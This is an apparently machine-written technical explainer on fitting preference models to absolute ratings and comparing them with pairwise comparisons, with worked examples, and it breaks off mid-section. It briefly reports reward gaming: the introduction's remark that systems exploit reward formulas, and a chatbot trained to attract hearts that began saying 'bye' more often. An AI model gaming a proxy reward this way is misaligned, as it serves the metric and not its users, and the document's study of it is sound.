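# Learning preference models from absolute ratings, with active query selection

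## Preference models, absolute ratings and the cost of labels

A preference model is a function that scores each item by how good people find it. An item may be a language model's answer to a prompt, a search result, or a robot's movement. Researchers also call it a reward model because it often supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that score higher. Developers fit the function to judgments from people or from another model, then use it to score items that nobody has judged.

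Preference models are needed because good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. A designer who writes a reward formula for either will probably leave something out, and a system that maximises the formula may exploit the gap. A person could score every action instead, but training would have to wait for that person. With a preference model, people judge a limited number of items and the model scores the far larger number that training produces.

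The best-known use of preference models is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a preference model to people's judgments of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure for an image generator. Annotators look at one picture at a time and score it from 1 to 5, once for quality (clarity, lighting, texture) and once for fidelity (correct structure, no artificial smoothing). A model fitted to such scores then guides the generator's training.

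Developers also use the numbers for evaluation. They can compare two versions of a system by the average score of their outputs, or discard every item that scores below a threshold. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists such filtering among the practical advantages of scoring items one at a time. *Remedy-R* (2025) presents an evaluation model for machine translation, trained partly on translations that people scored from 0 to 100. In web search, annotators grade how relevant a document is to a query, and a model fitted to the grades can rank results for new queries. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, give these relevance judgments as their reason for studying scores alongside rankings.

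### One prompt, labelled three ways

Suppose a language model has produced four answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" A rater can label them in at least three ways.

| Answer | Absolute rating, 1 to 5 | One pairwise comparison | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Water expands when it freezes, because its molecules settle into an open lattice. That makes ice less dense than liquid water." | 5 | | 1st |
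| B: "Ice is less dense than water." | 4 | better | 2nd |
| C: "Ice floats because of the air bubbles inside it." | 2 | worse | 3rd |
| D: "Ice floats because it is cold." | 2 | | 4th |

An absolute rating is a score for one item on a fixed scale, and the rater needs to see only that item. A pairwise comparison records which of two items is better. A full ranking puts all the items in order, so ranking four answers gives the results of all six pairwise comparisons between them.

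The ratings and the ranking overlap, but each contains information the other lacks. The ratings show that B is two points above C and that A is about as good as the scale allows. The ranking shows neither, since it would look the same for four excellent answers or four poor ones. But it does separate C from D, which have the same rating on the five-point scale.

The types of label also differ in how much work they require from the rater. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that someone who scores a single item has no other item to compare it with, so they must keep their scores consistent from one item to the next without a reference point. Different raters may also use the scale differently. In a comparison, the second item provides the standard. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give and less prone to bias, though each one provides little information. Rankings provide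 more, but the rater has to keep more items in mind.

A reward model does not have to take the same form as its training labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes pointwise reward models, which score each response separately, from pairwise ones, which pick the better of two responses. A preference model that gives each item a number is pointwise, even if all its training labels were pairwise comparisons.

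### Items, rewards and noise

A computer needs a numerical description of each item. The feature vector x is a list of d numbers that represents the item, and in the simplest preference models the reward, meaning the item's true but unobserved quality, is a weighted sum of those numbers:

reward = x·θ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d

The weights θ are the same for all items, and they are unknown. Fitting the model means estimating them.

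For the answers about ice, suppose d = 3. The first feature is a constant 1, the second measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and the third measures completeness from 0 to 1. Let the true weights be θ = (1, 3, 1), so accuracy matters three times as much as completeness. Answer A has x = (1, 1, 1) and a reward of 5. Answer B is accurate but explains nothing further, so it has x = (1, 1, 0) and a reward of 4. Answer C has x = (1, 0.25, 0.25) and a reward of 2, and answer D has x = (1, 0.2, 0) and a reward of 1.6.

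Real features are rarely this easy to interpret. For text, they commonly come from the last layer of a neural network, as in the language-model part of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, and a single feature may have no plain meaning. Because the network has already done the complicated processing, a weighted sum of these features is less crude than it looks. Features in robotics are often more tangible. The slides write the reward of a trajectory, the path of a movement through time, as known features multiplied by unknown weights. For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from the centre of the lane.

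A rater does not report the reward exactly. Mukherjee and colleagues model a rating y as

y = x·θ + η

where η is noise. Answer D has a reward of 1.6 and received a 2, so here η = 0.4. They assume that the noise is independent from one rating to the next, that it averages zero, and that it is "1-sub-Gaussian", which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Under these assumptions errors cancel: the average of many ratings of the same item approaches its reward. The zero average is the assumption to watch. A rater who is always half a point too generous violates it, and further ratings from the same person will not correct the error.

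Once the developer has estimated θ, the model can score any item that has a feature vector. One way to judge the model is the ranking loss, the number of item pairs it puts in the wrong order. If the model orders the four answers A, C, B, D, it has one of the six pairs wrong and the loss is 1. Mukherjee and colleagues sum this count over all prompts. The ranking loss ignores errors that don't change the order. A model that scores every answer one point too high has a ranking loss of zero, but it would let bad answers through a filter with a fixed threshold.

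### Pool, query and budget

The pool is the set of unrated items available to the developer. A query is one request for a rating, or for ratings of every item in a list, and the budget n is the number of queries the developer can pay for. Mukherjee and colleagues work with lists. Their pool holds L prompts with K answers each, and a rater who receives a prompt scores all K answers. With 10,000 prompts and four answers to each, the pool contains 40,000 items. A budget of 500 queries buys 2,000 ratings, which cover at most 5 per cent of the pool. The developer may also send out the same prompt twice, since the second set of ratings has fresh noise and so adds information.

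The labeling budget is small because human judgment is expensive. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that hires professionals to evaluate AI output, was paying out about $2 million a day. Its advertisements offered from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts, and the company put the average at $86. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

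These sums pay for many kinds of training data besides ratings, but the hourly rates allow a rough estimate of what a rating costs. If an expert needs five minutes to read and score an answer, a rating costs about $7 at $86 an hour and about $33 at $400 an hour. Ten thousand ratings would cost about $72,000 at the lower rate and $333,000 at the higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference label at about $1 to more than $10, which fits the lower estimate.

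A developer can use a language model in place of a human rater by prompting it for a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) calls pointwise rating. Lambert puts the price of an AI label at less than one cent, though the computing bill still grows with every item. Bias is a larger problem than price. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise but biased, for example because AI judges tend to favour their own output. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so a developer cannot simply replace a few thousand careful human ratings with a few million automatic ones.

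### Why some ratings teach more than others

When labels are scarce, it matters which items receive them. Suppose a pool contains a hundred answers that are almost copies of one another, as can easily happen when a developer samples the same language model repeatedly on one prompt. Their feature vectors are nearly identical, so their rewards are too, and rating one effectively rates them all. If each rating has noise of one point, the typical error of the estimated reward after n ratings is 1/√n points. The error is 1 point after one rating and 0.5 after four, and the hundredth rating only reduces it from 0.1005 to 0.1000.

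Mukherjee and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, an item that nothing else in the pool can replace. Every prompt has two answers, and the second always has the feature vector (0, 0, 1). The first has (1, 0, 0) for every prompt except the last, where it has (0, 1, 0). Only that answer carries information about θ₂, the second weight.

Suppose there are 100 prompts and a budget of 100 queries. A developer who draws prompts at random, with repeats allowed, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of never drawing the last one and so learning nothing about θ₂. On average, the last prompt is drawn once. The estimate of θ₂ is then off by about a point, while the other 99 queries estimate θ₁ to within about a tenth of a point. If the developer instead looks at the feature vectors beforehand and sends half the queries to the last prompt, both weights have a typical error of 0.14,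 which is slightly worse for θ₁ but much better for θ₂. The estimate of the third weight is equally accurate either way, because every query includes a rating of an answer with the vector (0, 0, 1).

Active query selection uses a rule to choose which items to have rated, instead of drawing them at random. The rule is based on the uncertainty that more data can remove, not on the noise that would remain in any single rating however much the developer already knew.

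How useful the even split is depends on the purpose. A developer who wants as few misordered pairs as possible in this pool gains very little, because only one pair of answers in the example involves θ₂. The gain is large for someone who wants no item to be badly misjudged, or who expects answers of the unusual kind to become common later, which can happen when a language model changes its style during training. But an unusual item may also be worthless, such as a garbled answer of a kind that will never recur. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore mention how representative an item is as a second consideration beside uncertainty, and some selection rules give more weight to items from crowded parts of the pool. All such rules also depend on the features. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have the same vector, no rule based on the vectors can detect that both need a rating.

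A developer with a pool and a budget therefore faces three questions. The first is how to fit the model, including whether to treat the step from 2 to 3 on the scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The second is how to choose the queries, either all n before the first rating arrives or each one based on the ratings so far. The third is what limit n queries can guarantee on the error for any item or on the number of misordered pairs, and how much that guarantee depends on raters' errors averaging zero.

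## Fitting a preference model to scores

The simplest way to fit a preference model is to treat each score as a noisy measurement of the reward and find the function that best fits all the scores. Other estimators rely on weaker assumptions, such as that a 4 means only "better than a 3", or only "good".

### Least squares

Least squares chooses the weights θ that make the total squared gap between scores and predictions as small as possible:

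L(θ) = Σ (y − x·θ)²

Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 10, and each answer has two features: whether it states the conclusion, and whether it gives the reasons. An answer with only the conclusion, x = (1, 0), scores 2. One with only the reasons, (0, 1), scores 3. One with both, (1, 1), scores 5.5. No weights fit all three scores, since the first two call for θ = (2, 3), which predicts 5 for the complete answer. Setting the derivative of L to zero for each weight gives two equations:

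2θ₁ + θ₂ = 7.5
θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 8.5

The solution is θ ≈ (2.17, 3.17), which gives predictions of 2.17, 3.17 and 5.33. The fit therefore spreads the half-point conflict evenly over the three answers. The coefficients on the left depend only on the features, so a developer can calculate how precisely a set of ratings would determine θ before collecting them.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features and raters' errors average zero, the least-squares estimate is correct on average, however those errors are distributed. If the reward is not a weighted sum, least squares finds the best linear approximation for the sampled items, so a different choice of items gives different weights, even with unlimited ratings.

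With few ratings and many features, the equations have no unique solution. If raters had scored only the complete answer, any two weights that add up to 5.5 would fit perfectly. Ridge regularisation removes the ambiguity by adding a penalty λ(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the loss. A very small λ gives weights close to θ = (2.75, 2.75), the smallest that fit. A larger λ reduces accuracy. With all three scores and λ = 1, the weights shrink to (1.75, 2.25) and the prediction for the complete answer drops from 5.33 to 4. Developers usually choose λ by checking predictions against held-back ratings. They also subtract the average score first, because the penalty would otherwise pull predictions towards 0 instead of towards the average. Gaussian-process reward models extend the same idea from weighted sums to smooth curves.

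For language models, the usual form of least squares is a regression head, a small layer that turns a network's internal representation into a score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, attached one to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The head takes the representation of the response's last token and outputs five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training reduces the mean squared error against annotators' scores on a five-point scale. A version that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The five-number version scored 92.4, and models that they trained on pairwise comparisons of the same responses did about as well. Training also changes the network beneath the head, so the features change during the fit and no formula gives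 the solution directly.

The weakness of squared error is that it uses raters' scores directly. A rater who has given a good answer a 5, the top score, cannot score an excellent one higher. The loss also treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, though nobody asked raters to space their scores evenly.

### Ordered categories with learned thresholds

An ordinal model keeps the order of the categories and drops the equal spacing. It describes a rater who perceives the reward r(x) with some noise, compares the impression with a series of cut points c₁ < c₂ < …, and reports the category in which it falls. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then

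P(score at most k) = σ(c_k − r(x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For example, on a five-point scale with cut points at 1, 2, 3.5 and 5.5, the formula gives an answer with a reward of 3 cumulative probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.92. Subtracting neighbours gives the chance of each score: 12 per cent for a 1, 15 for a 2, 35 for a 3, 30 for a 4 and 8 for a 5.

Fitting means choosing θ and the cut points together so that the observed scores are as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising a loss, the sum of −log P(observed score). If the answer above received a 4, it adds −log 0.30, or 1.2, to the loss. Raising its reward to 4.5 would increase the probability of a 4 to 46 per cent and cut the loss to 0.8. The data also determine the gaps between cut points, which can differ in width. In this example, a 4 covers two units of reward and a 2 covers one.

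Equal spacing is a strong assumption because an error in it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose raters reserve the 5 for outstanding work, so that scores of 1 to 5 correspond to rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. System A receives two 4s and system B a 2 and a 5. A wins on average score, 4 to 3.5, but B wins on average reward, 3.5 to 3. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes leaderboards that average ordinal scores for this reason. It proposes instead a many-facet Rasch model, in which each step up the scale has its own threshold and the log-odds of taking that step also depend on the item's difficulty and the judge's severity. The error affects only averages over different items and the fitted weights. Individual items with many ratings are still ranked correctly, because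 a higher reward always means a higher average score.

Evaluating a fitted model raises the same difficulty. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó and Mizzaro, 2020) observes that popular measures either ignore the order of the classes, as precision and recall do, or assume distances between them, as mean absolute error does.

The threshold model works as easily with a neural network as with a weighted sum of features. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces the output layer of three language models with a reward head and learns the thresholds along with it. Its labels grade the strength of a preference on a Likert scale, and it compares thresholds that are symmetric around zero with thresholds that can fall anywhere. It also penalizes large thresholds so that training converges. Without a penalty, an ordinal model has no best fit if some weighted sum of the features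 sorts the ratings perfectly, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weights and thresholds grow.

Adding the same constant to every reward and every cut point leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the reward has no natural zero. If nobody uses a category, its fitted width shrinks to zero. The basic model also gives all raters the same cut points, which is hard to defend when one rater never gives a 5.

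### Rating-based reinforcement learning

In robotics, the rated item is a stretch of movement, but the control algorithm needs a reward for every moment within it. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this, RbRL, in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A person watches a clip of one or two seconds and puts it in one of n classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The reward model predicts a reward for each moment, and the clip's return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted slightly.

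To connect returns with classes, RbRL first rescales the returns so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then places the class boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the rater put there. Suppose six clips have rescaled returns of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and the rater called three clips bad, two neutral and one good. The first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth clips, at 0.4, and the second goes halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.85. This step matches only the number of clips in each class, so the clips themselves may be quite different from the ones the rater put there.

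The probability that a clip with rescaled return R belongs to class i, whose boundaries are Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, is proportional to

exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where k expresses how consistent the rater is. The exponent is positive only if R lies between the two boundaries. With k = 30, the clip at 0.5 has a probability of 7 per cent of being bad, 93 per cent of being neutral and 0.2 per cent of being good. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of −log probability over the classes that the rater chose. If the rater called this clip bad, it adds 2.6 to the loss, and training lowers its return.

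The formula looks different from the threshold model but is closely related to it. The R² term is the same for every class and cancels, which leaves log-odds of k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) for class i+1 against class i. The odds are even at the boundary Bᵢ₊₁ and shift steadily towards the higher class as the return rises. With two classes, this is ordinary logistic regression. White and colleagues describe each class as most probable at its midpoint. Under this formula, that is roughly true of the inner classes, but the top class is most probable at a return of 1 and the bottom class at a return of 0.

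Setting boundaries from counts lets the method adapt to strict and lenient raters. It also makes the boundaries depend on which clips the rater happened to see. Early in training a robot moves almost at random, so most clips are bad and the bad class takes up most of the range. A single extreme clip compresses the rescaled returns of all the others.

In simulated tasks with artificial ratings, RbRL could beat a method that learned from pairwise comparisons, but the best number of rating classes varied. Five or six worked best for a walking figure, and two or three for a four-legged robot. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running cheetah, three to seven classes gave better results than two or eight, on three runs each. The study also had 20 non-experts spend 30 minutes giving ratings, with only two classes, and 30 minutes giving comparisons. With their labels, RbRL did as well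 as the comparison method or better, and they gave 14.0 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons.

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, later found the method sensitive to its settings. They varied k from 0.1 to 10 and recommend values near 1, although the best value changed with the task and the differences were often within the noise. At k = 1, the example clip has nearly equal class probabilities of 34, 37 and 30 per cent, so a setting can be good for training without giving realistic predictions of the rater's choice. Rose, White and colleagues also tried a formula based on the distance from the middle of the class. It differs algebraically from the original only in removing a bonus for wide classes, so the two formulas are equivalent when all classes are equally wide.

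### Adding a regression term

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, so it penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. This is true of a classifier with a separate output for every class, but less true of RbRL, which computes all the class probabilities from one return. In the six-clip example, the clip with a return of 1 adds 2.8 to the loss if the rater called it neutral and 18.1 if the rater called it bad.

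To fix this, they train on classification and regression together. The regression target for a clip is log(1 + α Σ y), where the sum counts the clip's rating y once per time step and α is 0.5. For a clip of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The logarithm keeps the targets small, but it also puts most of their range between ratings 0 and 1. The spacing is no longer equal, but it still comes from a formula rather than from the raters.

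The combined loss is

L_class/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_reg/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ as well as the reward model. For fixed losses, the best λ₁² equals the classification loss and the best λ₂² equals the regression loss. The term with the smaller loss therefore gets the larger weight, which Wu and colleagues interpret as confidence in that view of the ratings.

On six simulated control tasks, with 2,000 artificial ratings and ten runs per setting, the combined loss consistently beat RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat an algorithm that had access to the true reward. This comparison favours the combined loss, because the suitable number differed between tasks and a developer would not know it in advance. Fixed equal weights or regression alone did slightly better in a few settings. The experiments used no human ratings, and the artificial ones had none of the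 inconsistency that the method is meant to handle. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that keeps RbRL's reward model and also uses the classes to push the robot's behaviour away from low-rated clips.

### Fitting ranks

R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), from Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor's *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), uses no class boundaries. Each training step draws one clip from every rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the classes. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean of the squared differences, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns change places and provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses "soft"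 ranks that change smoothly.

If the ratings contain no errors, the model can represent the true reward, and the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones, this loss is zero exactly when every clip has a higher return than every clip from a lower class. All reward functions consistent with the ratings, and no others, therefore minimise the loss, a property that Kharyal and colleagues call complete and minimal. RbRL lacks this property because its loss favours particular positions inside a class, so the true reward may not minimise it.

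The result still holds when the soft ranks have small errors. If there are n classes and each soft rank is off by at most ε, a correct order has a loss of at most ε². The smallest mistake, swapping two neighbouring clips, has a loss of at least 2(1 − ε)²/n. A correct order therefore has a lower loss than any wrong one as long as ε is below (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), which is about 0.39 for five classes.

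Kharyal and colleagues show that, when ratings contain errors, the expected loss is smallest if each clip's soft rank equals its average rating. R4 therefore still finds the right order if the average ratings are in the right order. Least squares has the same target, the mean of the category numbers. Their analysis leaves out the effect of drawing clips by their noisy ratings.

Human data give some support to leaving the position within a class open. When two responses in Wang and colleagues' dataset had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

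Kharyal and colleagues tested the loss most cleanly by training R4 and RbRL on the same fixed sets of clips with simulated ratings, for three robot tasks and five runs each. R4 did better in all three tasks, but its final return was significantly higher only for Reacher, a robot arm that moves to a target (−19.9 against −39.1). In the other two, the difference was significant over the whole learning curve. They also moved some clips to a neighbouring class, and R4 with 80 per cent of its labels altered did about as well as RbRL with 10 per cent altered.

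They also collected simulated ratings while the robot was learning, on six tasks, and compared R4 with RbRL and three methods that use pairwise comparisons. On four of the tasks, R4 had a higher final return than every other method. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, it had no significant advantage over RbRL (501 against 438 for walking, and 451 against 467 for running). The gaps were much larger on the other tasks, such as 737 against 77 for a walking figure. Some of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because Rose and colleagues reported returns of around 900 for RbRL on a Walker task with 1,000 ratings and a different learning algorithm. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings and rule for choosing clips, although it did about as well without them in two of three tasks.

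The eight participants in the human study could choose how many classes to use and add more as they went, and they ended up with 4 to 12. Some classes contained a single clip, which R4 draws at every step, so one careless rating can have a large effect. With 100 ratings from each participant, R4 still reached an average return of −27.7 on Reacher, against −44.6 for RbRL, and 1,410 on a hopping robot, against 724. Both differences were significant. Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the study had no comparison task to judge that figure against.

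### Good and bad labels

A scale with two categories, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, has a single cut point, so the threshold model becomes logistic regression, with P(good) = σ(r(x) − c). These labels can still produce a graded reward, because an item near the cut point will sometimes receive one label and sometimes the other. However, they give little information about the difference between two items that everyone calls good.

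Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a model of this kind at Meta to predict whether a user would add a heart to a chatbot's message. Users did so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers raised the share to 10 per cent in a training set of a million examples and minimised cross-entropy. The higher share makes training easier but inflates the predicted probabilities. The odds of a heart in the training data are about 111 times the real odds, so if the model is otherwise accurate, an output of 50 per cent corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9 per cent. The inflation does not change how the model ranks messages.

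Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to attract hearts, the preference model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. When Han and colleagues trained a version to attract hearts, hearts rose by 28 per cent, but the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The preference model had estimated the probability of a heart accurately, but hearts were an imperfect sign of quality.

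It is also possible to skip the reward model and train the language model on good and bad labels directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do this with a loss inspired by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO defines an implied reward

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The reference point z measures how far the model has drifted from that copy overall. A good answer has the loss λ_D[1 − σ(β(r − z))], and a bad one λ_U[1 − σ(β(z − r))]. With β = 0.1, both weights at 1, r = 12 and z = 2, the loss is 0.27 if the answer is good and 0.73 if it is bad. Training makes good answers more probable, but a general drift that raises z along with r gains nothing.

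The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. With ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D between 10 and 15 and a λ_U of 1. For ratings with more than two levels, they suggest treating scores above a threshold as good and giving extreme scores more weight, but do not develop the idea. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression.

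Standard logistic regression keeps adjusting the model to fit examples that it fits very badly, whereas in KTO the influence of these examples fades to nothing. This protects KTO against wrong labels, but it can also cause the model to ignore hard examples whose labels are correct.

In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers, for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still did so on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. Most of the labels came from splitting pairwise comparisons, marking the winner as good and the loser as bad, so these results are weaker evidence about labels that raters give to answers one at a time. A test closer to that case kept one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent. KTO then won 63 per cent of comparisons with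 a reference answer and DPO won 60 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to diffusion language models.

### A distribution over grades

If half the raters give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5, least squares predicts a 3. The threshold model can't fit both this answer and another that nearly everyone scores 3 with one shared set of cut points. A reward model can avoid the problem by predicting a separate probability for each grade.

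*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains such a distribution from a language model without adding a new layer. It prompts the model to grade an answer, takes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 as the next token, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then uses the average grade under this distribution as the score. Using the most probable grade instead lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

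The model predicts a probability for each grade an answer could receive, but it is trained on pairs of answers. The loss is −log of the probability that a grade drawn for the better answer exceeds one drawn for the worse. For example, suppose there are three grades, and their probabilities, from lowest to highest, are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the better answer and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the worse. The better answer gets the higher grade with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. Training on pairs alone pushes the better answer's grade towards 9 and the worse answer's towards 1, even when both are excellent or both are poor, so a grade of 7 has no fixed meaning.

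The method labels some answers "good", "normal" or "bad" and steers their probability into grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. The effect on ranking was mixed, with the 32-billion-parameter version's average score over four benchmarks falling from 74.2 to 73.9. Calibration clearly improved. On RewardBench, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured on the three broad levels, fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

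### Scale, order or probability

| Estimator | What it recovers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | A scale in rating points | Equal steps between scores |
| Threshold model | A scale in units of rater noise, and a probability for each score | Raters share the cut points |
| RbRL | An order, with distances that depend on the rated clips | Classes of reasonable size |
| Multi-task loss | An order, with distances largely set by a formula | The formula suits the task |
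| R4 | An order between classes | Average ratings in the right order |
| Good/bad classifier | The probability of a good label | Correction for any resampling |
| KTO | A trained language model, with only an implied reward | Labels that reflect quality |
| Distribution over grades | A probability for each grade | Quality labels that anchor the grades |

An order is enough to choose the best of several answers, but a filter with a fixed threshold needs a scale or a probability.

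Reinforcement learning depends on the distances between returns as well as their order, because it maximises the average return. Suppose a robot can either produce a neutral movement every time or gamble, with equal chances of a bad and a good one. If the returns for bad, neutral and good are 0, 1.2 and 2, the gamble averages 1 and the neutral movement is better. If they are 0, 1.2 and 10, the gamble averages 5 and is better. Both sets of returns rank the movements in the same order and have an R4 loss of zero, so the ratings don't determine which option is better, and the robot's behaviour depends on which set the model happens to learn.

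## What a rating tells compared with a pairwise choice

Developers who doubt that raters use a scale consistently can ask for pairwise comparisons instead, which do not depend on how a rater spaces the scale. But comparisons do not measure the overall level of quality, and they measure large gaps between items much less precisely than small ones. Which kind of label is better value for money depends mostly on how noisy each is.

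### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model of comparisons, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that the outcome depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the same function as in the threshold model. In the example about ice, answer B has a reward of 4 and answer C a reward of 2, so a rater prefers B with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent. The rewards of C and D differ by only 0.4, so the probability of preferring the one with the higher reward falls to 60 per cent. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives an equivalent form, in which each item has a strength of eʳ and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative curve of a normal distribution instead of σ.

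Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant. In a linear model the probability is σ((x_A − x_B)·θ), so any feature with the same value for both items cancels. The first feature of the ice answers is always 1, so its weight θ₁ can be estimated from a few ratings but not from any number of comparisons.

The items in the pool share a single unknown constant only if a chain of comparisons also links them all. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters compare items only within each of two domains, the data give no basis for comparing rewards between the domains. Language-model data usually have this form because raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

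How much a constant added to every score for one prompt matters depends on how the scores are used. Whitfill and Slocum show in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that it cannot change which candidate language model is best, because a model has to answer every prompt it receives and the constant therefore adds the same amount to every candidate's average. But it can change which answers pass a fixed threshold. The best comparison-trained model of Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and those scores can be compared only with scores for other answers to the same prompt. They recommend a model fitted to ratings for filtering.

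### How precisely n labels measure a gap

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the gap between two items and can pay for n labels. If half of them are ratings of the first item and half are ratings of the second, with noise variance s², each average has a variance of 2s²/n. The estimated gap then has a variance of

4s²/n

With comparisons, the developer observes the share of raters who prefer the first item and converts it to a gap by taking the log-odds. If the true share is p, the observed share has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The conversion multiplies small errors by 1/(p(1−p)), so for large n the gap has a variance of

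1/(n·p(1−p))

| True gap | Raters who prefer the better item | Variance from n comparisons | Variance from n ratings, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4/n | 4/n |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1/n | 4/n |
| 3 | 95% | 22/n | 4/n |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150/n | 4/n |

Comparisons measure large gaps between items poorly because nearly every rater gives the same answer. With a gap of 3, the better item has a 38 per cent chance of winning all 20 of 20 comparisons, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Ratings do not have this problem unless an item reaches the end of the scale.

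By these formulas, n ratings are more precise than n comparisons if s is below 1 for equal items, or below about 2.4 for items with a gap of 3. But in a comparison the rater must read two items. If reading takes most of the time, n ratings take as long as n/2 comparisons, so for the same rating time the limits on s rise to 1.4 and 3.3. These figures assume that all raters use the scale in the same way, since offsets between raters can add to the error.

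Suppose raters compare two items by privately scoring both and naming the one with the higher score. If the errors in these scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, with a variance of about 1.64, the choices match the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. If the raters reported their scores, n readings would estimate the gap between the items with a variance of 6.6/n. Using the same n readings to make n/2 comparisons gives a variance of 8/n for equal items and 44/n for a gap of 3. Comparisons made this way always do worse, because the rater discards the size of the difference before answering. Comparisons can do better only if people judge two items side by side more accurately than they score them separately.

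### Noise in human judgments

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them to give either numbers or comparisons. They converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. The results below come from a revised version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

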